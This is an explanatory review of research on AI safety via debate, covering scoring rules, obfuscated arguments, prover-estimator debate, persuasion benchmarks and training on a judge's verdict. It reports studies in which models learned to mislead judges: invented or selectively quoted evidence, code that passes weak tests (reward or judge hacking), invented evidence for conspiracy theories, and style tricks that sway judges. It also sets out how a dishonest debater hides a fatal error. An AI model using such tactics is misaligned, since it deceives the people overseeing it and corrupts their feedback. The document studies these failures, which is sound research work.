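A judge can simply vote for the answer she believes at the end of the debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a graded version of this rule, in which judges reported a credence in each answer. A debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final credence in the debater's answer, so raising that credence from 50% to 60% improved the score from −1 to about −0.74. The judge's own score was log₂ of her credence in the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. To maximize her expected score, she had to report her true credence and stop when she expected further debate to gain her less than the penalty.

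Honest voting keeps the verdict a measure of the judge's belief, but it can be a poor signal for training debaters. Early in training, both sides say many false things. If Bob catches Alice in a lie, the judge learns little about whether Bob's own answer is right, so her credence hardly moves and Bob gets almost no reward for catching it. A different problem arises late in training, at least if the debaters choose their own answers. Suppose the judge has learned that the debater who answers first is right 95% of the time, and her credence in that debater's answer falls to 85% when the opponent exposes a lie. She still votes for the first debater, so the lie goes unpenalized.

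Under a stricter rule, the first debater caught in a falsehood would lose. But then the safest strategy would be to say as little as possible, since the opponent could attack every extra statement. In the prime-counting game, Alice would state her total and refuse to split it. Competitive debaters often let unanswered claims stand, but that convention would allow whoever speaks last to say anything.

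Barnes and Christiano describe a more promising rule in *Debate update*. Each debater states a set of claims, the opponent objects to one of them, and the next round is about that claim alone. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater can lose because of a lie even if exposing it would not have changed the judge's mind about the original question.

The disadvantage of this rule is that the verdict may no longer match what the judge believes. She may have to rule against the answer she finds more probable because its defender made one bad claim. She also has to assume that the debaters could have defended every claim that nobody challenged. That assumption is unsafe early in training, when debaters miss obvious errors, and has no basis when a claim comes too late for anyone to challenge it. Measuring belief change therefore requires the honest rule, though a developer training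 debaters has reason to prefer the other.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people in all the roles. They found fixes for several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but found no way to stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is hard to factor. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater denies this, claiming first that there is no prime factor below some number X and then that there is none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and so can only reply, "One of these is wrong and I don't know which." The dishonest debater can say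 the same about the steps in the proof that the quick test works.

A judge could probably tell these two arguments apart because they look so different. In the physics debates, however, Barnes and Christiano could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. To do this, you assert a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong, say that it supports your answer, and repeat. You end up either defending something true or accumulating false claims that your opponent hasn't caught, and with enough of those you can support almost anything.

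Suppose such an argument has 200 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the false one 5% of the time. The rest of the time, she sees ten correct steps and hears one debater say the argument is sound and the other say there is an error somewhere. She would see and hear the same if the argument were sound and the objector were lying. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may let a judge trust arguments too long for her to read, but only if they are short enough, or robust enough, that random checking would expose a fatal flaw.

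### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only says how probable each part of it is.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability of "yes". The prover earns a small reward if the two agree.
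2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the larger claim, the prover gains in proportion to the gap for having called its direction correctly, or loses as much for having called it wrongly.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
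6. In the last round, the human judge rules on the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator was from her ruling.

The estimator's score is always the prover's score with the sign reversed.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither debater can tell which is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover gains only by picking a subclaim for which this estimate is badly wrong, but it has to guess and will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover tries the same trick on that subclaim, the next error will be at most 1 point.

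The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest argument. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims, a little doubt about each adds up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

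Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. To overturn the claim that most studies support the drug, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000, because a doubt of 0.1% about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. With a ρ that large, the protocol takes no less work than checking the whole proof.

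If the argument is stable and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises, an honest prover can guarantee an average score of at least some positive amount, whatever the estimator does. Against a dishonest prover, the estimator can keep the average score close to zero, even if the argument is unstable. The extra computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per claim, so it is manageable only if each claim splits into a few subclaims. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

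In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the proofs but didn't think they should change many minds about how serious obfuscation is. The original difficulty was telling long, delicate honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both. Another reader asked what happens if the human judge has a systematic bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. Irving agreed that this could break the method, and added that many organisations plan to use AI systems for safety research and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

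The protocol has done badly in its first training experiment. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in the two roles. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory, because their models never learned the basic game and the experiment therefore couldn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

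### Experiments with a hidden text

Two 2022 experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that debate didn't help human judges answer hard questions about a long text they hadn't read in full. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges did no better with the arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counterarguments, with the same result.

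Michael and colleagues let each debate run as long as the judge wanted, and hired skilled debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't see. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers traced 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, and 46% of the errors in debate to honest debaters who missed a good argument or quotation. With GPT-4 as the speaker, debate and consultancy did equally well.

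Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates used similar stories, three rounds and verified quotations. For each turn, a model generated 16 candidate arguments and selected the most persuasive.

| Experiment | Speakers | Judges | Right with no speaker | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
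|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In both experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%. The AI judges did little better. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were right about 51% of the time before consultancy and 49% after.

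These comparisons don't show whether debate helps because the debaters reply to each other or simply because the judge hears both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the speakers never respond to each other. Most of debate's improvement over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time after debate, 82.2% after double consultancy and 73.5% after a single consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%.

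### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the effects were weak or absent where the judge could see all the relevant information.

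Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether debate helps in that situation, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A proposer solved each problem and defended its solution. A critic, which was the same model in a different role, chose whether to agree. A weaker model, which saw both the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an assigned answer, so this version was a fairer comparison than one in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

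They scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution for itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
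|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Fewer wrong approvals would be especially useful to a developer who trains a model on the verdicts, because approving a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning.

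Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than a judge who saw only the solution. The judges in those pairs also tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. In all five pairs the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage can't explain why debate helped some pairs and not others.

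Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show that each is necessary. The researchers' follow-up also casts some doubt on whether the judges checked the critic's claims. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, although they had been told to check. If so, the judges' accuracy depends almost entirely on the critic's skill.

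Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the pairs that benefited, verdicts were the same in 94% to 99% of cases whether judges saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The self-play study also found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Neither result shows whether rebuttals would be useful in training, where the threat of a reply might discourage a debater from lying.

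The follow-up added mathematics problems, on which debate's measured benefit depended on the baseline. With gpt-oss, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution, with nobody arguing for it. The consultant made the judge less accurate, and adding a critic only brought the score back to about where it had been. With the larger Qwen pair, debate scored 0.690, consultancy 0.535 and the solution alone 0.641, so the critic did more than offset the consultant's effect.

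A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because it rewards judges who give a more even mix of verdicts. The researchers replied that ordinary accuracy rose by about 11 points in both logic pairs and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. The commenter also said that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary and that the setup was closer to an assisted grader, which the researchers accepted. Their experiment shows the value of a skilled second opinion, but it doesn't test the 2018 proposal's premise that a refuter can beat a determined liar.

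### Why hiding the text helps debate

A judge who can't see the story starts out close to guessing. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, her prior was between 45% and 55%. Every genuine quotation therefore gives her new information. A consultant defending the wrong answer can choose quotations that support it, and she may never learn that a decisive sentence exists. An opponent who has read the story can quote that sentence. Much of debate's advantage in these experiments may therefore come from getting evidence to the judge rather than from helping her reason about it. Elasky and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, the advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage.

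Some real decisions resemble the hidden-text experiments. Jurors depend on two sides who know the case file far better than they do. A supervisor can't read all of the thousands of files an AI agent has worked through, but a second agent could quote a line that the first left out, and the supervisor could open the file to confirm it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute over a large software change that can be settled by checking which version of a library the company is running. The judge can do that without understanding the rest of the code.

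Most people who consult an AI model have no opposing speaker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, although an ordinary assistant isn't told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Many arguments about alignment don't depend on text hidden from the judge. If the question is whether a monitoring method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones, the judge can read every paper the debaters have read, but none of them settles it. An opponent can help her only by reasoning better than she does, in a way she can check. Elasky and colleagues studied this situation, except that they could use an answer key to check whether the critic was right.

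## Persuasive style and factual content

An opponent can attack a bad argument, but the judge still has to see what is wrong with it. She may also respond to features unrelated to the evidence, such as how long a speech is or how technical it sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much a debater can gain from such features.

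### Detective stories with known culprits

The researchers had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One speaker accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each speaker had one turn to describe the case, one to make the accusation and one to answer the other side. Both worked from the same facts and were told not to invent any. The judges read only the debate, not the stories.

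Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques, and left the rest of the debate alone. They applied each technique to each side and wrote two versions of every combination. With one plain debate per story, that made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted

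log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + β × X

where X is 1 if the first speaker used a technique, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. The shift toward the manipulated side is half the difference between the probability of choosing the first speaker at X = 1 and at X = −1. It came to 8.6 percentage points, so moving a technique from one speaker to the other changed the vote by about 17 points.

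| Technique | What the speaker does | Shift toward that speaker, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Repositions facts already mentioned, to exploit the pull of first impressions | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Adds technical or legal-sounding terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Extra length | Speaks for longer and gives one more reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
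| All four pooled | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The study planned for only about 80 judges per technique, too few to reliably detect a shift of this size. The four estimates are similar, but the data can't show whether every technique works or which works best. Extra length, which models can also learn to exploit during training, has the highest estimate. But the longer speeches included an additional reason, so part of that effect may come from content.

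The researchers also selected the debates for their power to sway a judge. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched toward the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. A dishonest debater could screen its speeches the same way, so the 8.6-point figure is relevant to deliberate manipulation, but it probably overstates how much ordinary differences in style matter.

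The opposing speaker, however, couldn't respond to the technique. Liu and colleagues kept that speaker's words the same as in the plain debate, so nobody could tell the judge that the jargon was empty or the dilemma false. The experiment shows that having an opponent doesn't automatically protect a judge from style. It didn't test how much an opponent who attacked the style could help.

When asked afterward, only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that had used the manipulation. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The judges who noticed may have been more careful readers to begin with, so this doesn't prove that a warning would help. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

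Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but each story used only one order. With only two stories in each group, differences between the stories could explain the gap. The two figures average about 52%, so the judges did little better than guessing.

### Early persuasion benchmarks

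Liu and colleagues knew who the culprits were, but persuasion benchmarks usually have no known right answer to check against. An early example is Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. People and AI models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and then rated their support again. The study involved 3,832 people.

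Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, did about as well as the human writers, who were not experts in persuasion. Most readers either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point. As a control, the researchers showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and opinions hardly changed. That suggests the other scores were not just noise or politeness. But people already know the freezing point of water, so the control can't show whether they would resist a false claim about something unfamiliar.

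Anthropic gave the models four different sets of instructions, and their arguments were most persuasive when they were allowed to make up facts and sources. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than emotional language. Anthropic also tried using AI models as judges, but their ratings matched people's poorly. The researchers suspected that the models favoured their own arguments or agreed too readily with whatever they read.

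### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a much larger sample and conversations instead of single essays. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message.

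The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average.

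To see why facts worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training.

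A claim counts toward information density whether or not it is true. The researchers had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

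| Change to the persuader | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: pick the reply that another model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: train on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B: told to use invented information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

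The last row suggests that falsehoods are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. The researchers also found that conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The test with invented information is weak, though, because the instruction made only 2.5% more of the claims inaccurate. Anthropic's deceptive instructions may have succeeded for a related reason, since a writer who can make up facts always has something specific to say.

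### AI against expert persuaders

A newer study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models against skilled people at persuasion, including elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

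| Human persuaders | Movement they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their old conversations and saw what the AI would have said at each point. Afterwards, they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

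The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Listeners rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

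Across the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

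Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, listeners respond to the content of the claims, even if some of them are false. But listeners may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The number would then be a feature of style, like the extra length in the detective debates. The study can't distinguish these explanations, so its findings about information don't establish that listeners became better informed.

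The persuasion affected behaviour as well as stated opinions. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked with professional fundraising canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The effects faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A follow-up about 4.5 months after the donation experiment found no remaining effect on giving.

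### When listeners move because they learned something

A judge who hears good evidence for the first time should change their view, so persuasion isn't suspect in itself. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that accurate information can have this effect. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with specific counter-evidence, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

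*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The corrected main analyses include 2,044 people and show the same reduction of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

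Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a related experiment in which people's beliefs changed regardless of whether they thought the speaker was an AI or a person. This suggests that the arguments caused the change, not the speaker's identity. But arguments can be persuasive without being correct, and researchers can also use conspiracy theories to test this.

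### The same movement in both directions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. One participant started with 49% credence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, the participant's credence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

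A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the AI arguing against a theory was nearly always on the right side. In the first three experiments, average belief changed as follows.

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall when it argued against the theory, in points | Rise when it argued for the theory, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| As released | 12.9 | 11.9 |
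| As released, told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |

In the first two rows, the differences between the columns are not statistically significant. A belief-change score depends only on the prior and the posterior. If accurate evidence moves one listener from 55% to 43% and made-up claims move another from 55% to 67%, both speakers score 12 points. An evaluator needs further information, such as an answer key, to tell the two speakers apart.

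Large movements were more informative about which side the AI had argued. With the safeguards removed, 16% of listeners moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, and 7% did when it argued for one. If an onlooker thought both sides equally likely and then learned only that a listener had moved that far, they should put the probability that the AI argued against the theory at 16/(16 + 7), or about 70%.

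Asking listeners to rate the arguments doesn't solve the problem. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.1 out of 5 on average, and arguments against them at 3.8. But in the pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the AI followed its instructions, listeners gave the AI higher overall ratings when it argued against the theories.

Checking each claim helps more, but it can miss arguments that mislead with selected true facts, which researchers call paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

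Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote conspiracies by roughly two thirds without significantly weakening its case against them. In about 15% of conversations, the AI failed to argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it complied, it achieved only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. This remedy relies on the model being able to distinguish true claims from false ones, which is easier for claims about chemtrails than for claims about the safety of a system nobody has built yet.

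Corrections worked too. In the first experiment, they left people about 6 points less convinced of the theory than at the start. This is what we would expect whether judges follow the evidence or side with whoever spoke last.

The results also depended on which outcome was measured. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post against it rose by 22 points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, although both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People may be more careful about what they endorse in public than about the belief rating they give a researcher.

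### Persuasiveness as a risk

Debate researchers such as Khan and colleagues have sometimes made their speakers more persuasive to help the judge. AI developers who test persuasion for safety reasons treat a high score as a warning. A model that can change many people's minds could help someone run a scam or propaganda campaign, or could mislead the people who oversee it.

Developers disagree about where this risk belongs. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas, none of which is persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations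 of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, a threshold for severe risk. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The category remains in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026.

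To test AI models for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to an AI or to a comparison condition without one, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. Only some of the models have explicit instructions to steer people. The company measures efficacy, meaning how well a model changes minds, and propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics. On efficacy alone, a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories with accurate evidence would look as dangerous as one that talks people into them. Measuring tactics can help separate the two, but a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true facts may be hard to detect this way.

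## Training AI systems on a judge's verdict

A persuasion benchmark measures an existing model, whereas using the judge's verdict as a training reward changes the model so that the judge sides with it more often. The model can achieve this by giving more right answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge approves 90% of right answers whatever their tone, but 20% of wrong answers in a hesitant tone and 60% of wrong answers in a confident one. A model is right 40% of the time and sounds confident 10% of the time, so she approves about 50% of its answers. If training makes the model always sound confident, she approves 72%, though it is still right only 40% of the time. Without changing its tone, the model would have to be right 73% of the time to earn that much approval, which is much harder than learning to sound confident.

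The judge's tendency to approve confident mistakes mattered in 6 answers out of 100 before training and in 60 after it. An error grows like this only if it is systematic. If she approved some wrong answers purely at random, the model would have no pattern to learn.

A model trained on a judge's verdict can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking or, more specifically, judge hacking. The warning sign is that reward rises while accuracy falls or stays flat. Developers can see this only if they know the correct answers, so researchers mostly study the problem on mathematics, code and reading questions.

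### Human judges and ordinary feedback training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with human judges. They trained small models with standard methods for learning from human feedback. People then checked the models' answers from before and after the training. They had the passage and three minutes for reading questions, and ten minutes for programs, on which they could run their own tests.

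| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Share of wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, from general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, from two simple tests | 14.3 | Up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. On reading questions, they learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence. For code, the researchers designed the reward to imitate their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones, and its code became more difficult to read.

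Wen and colleagues did not deliberately train their models to mislead anyone, which may make the problem harder to detect. They tried a method for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on these models. The short time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, though many people who rate AI outputs also work quickly.

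### Training with an opponent

An opponent could make such tricks less effective by pointing them out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this by training one small model to win debates and another, the consultant, to persuade a judge with no opponent. The judge couldn't see the story being discussed. Both models persuaded the judge more often after training. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant's success rate rose from 36% to 50%.

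Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while consultancy training made no clear difference. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, and the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first.

The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not involved in the training. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about which versions of the debater were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultant had apparently learned some habits that worked on only one judge. As in the other hidden-text experiments, though, debate had the advantage of giving the judge new evidence.

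### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed that advantage by using mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the reward. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Each round of training works like this:

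1. The model, in the role of Alice, reasons privately about a competition-style problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes on whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
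5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon surpassed it. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model in two other ways: without Bob, and with no judge, using the correct answers as the reward. On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

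A gain of two points is small. The researchers give a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. After the peak, accuracy levelled off with Bob but fell without him, even as the reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the two points because, on a question with no answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its best would therefore be valuable even if that best were no higher.

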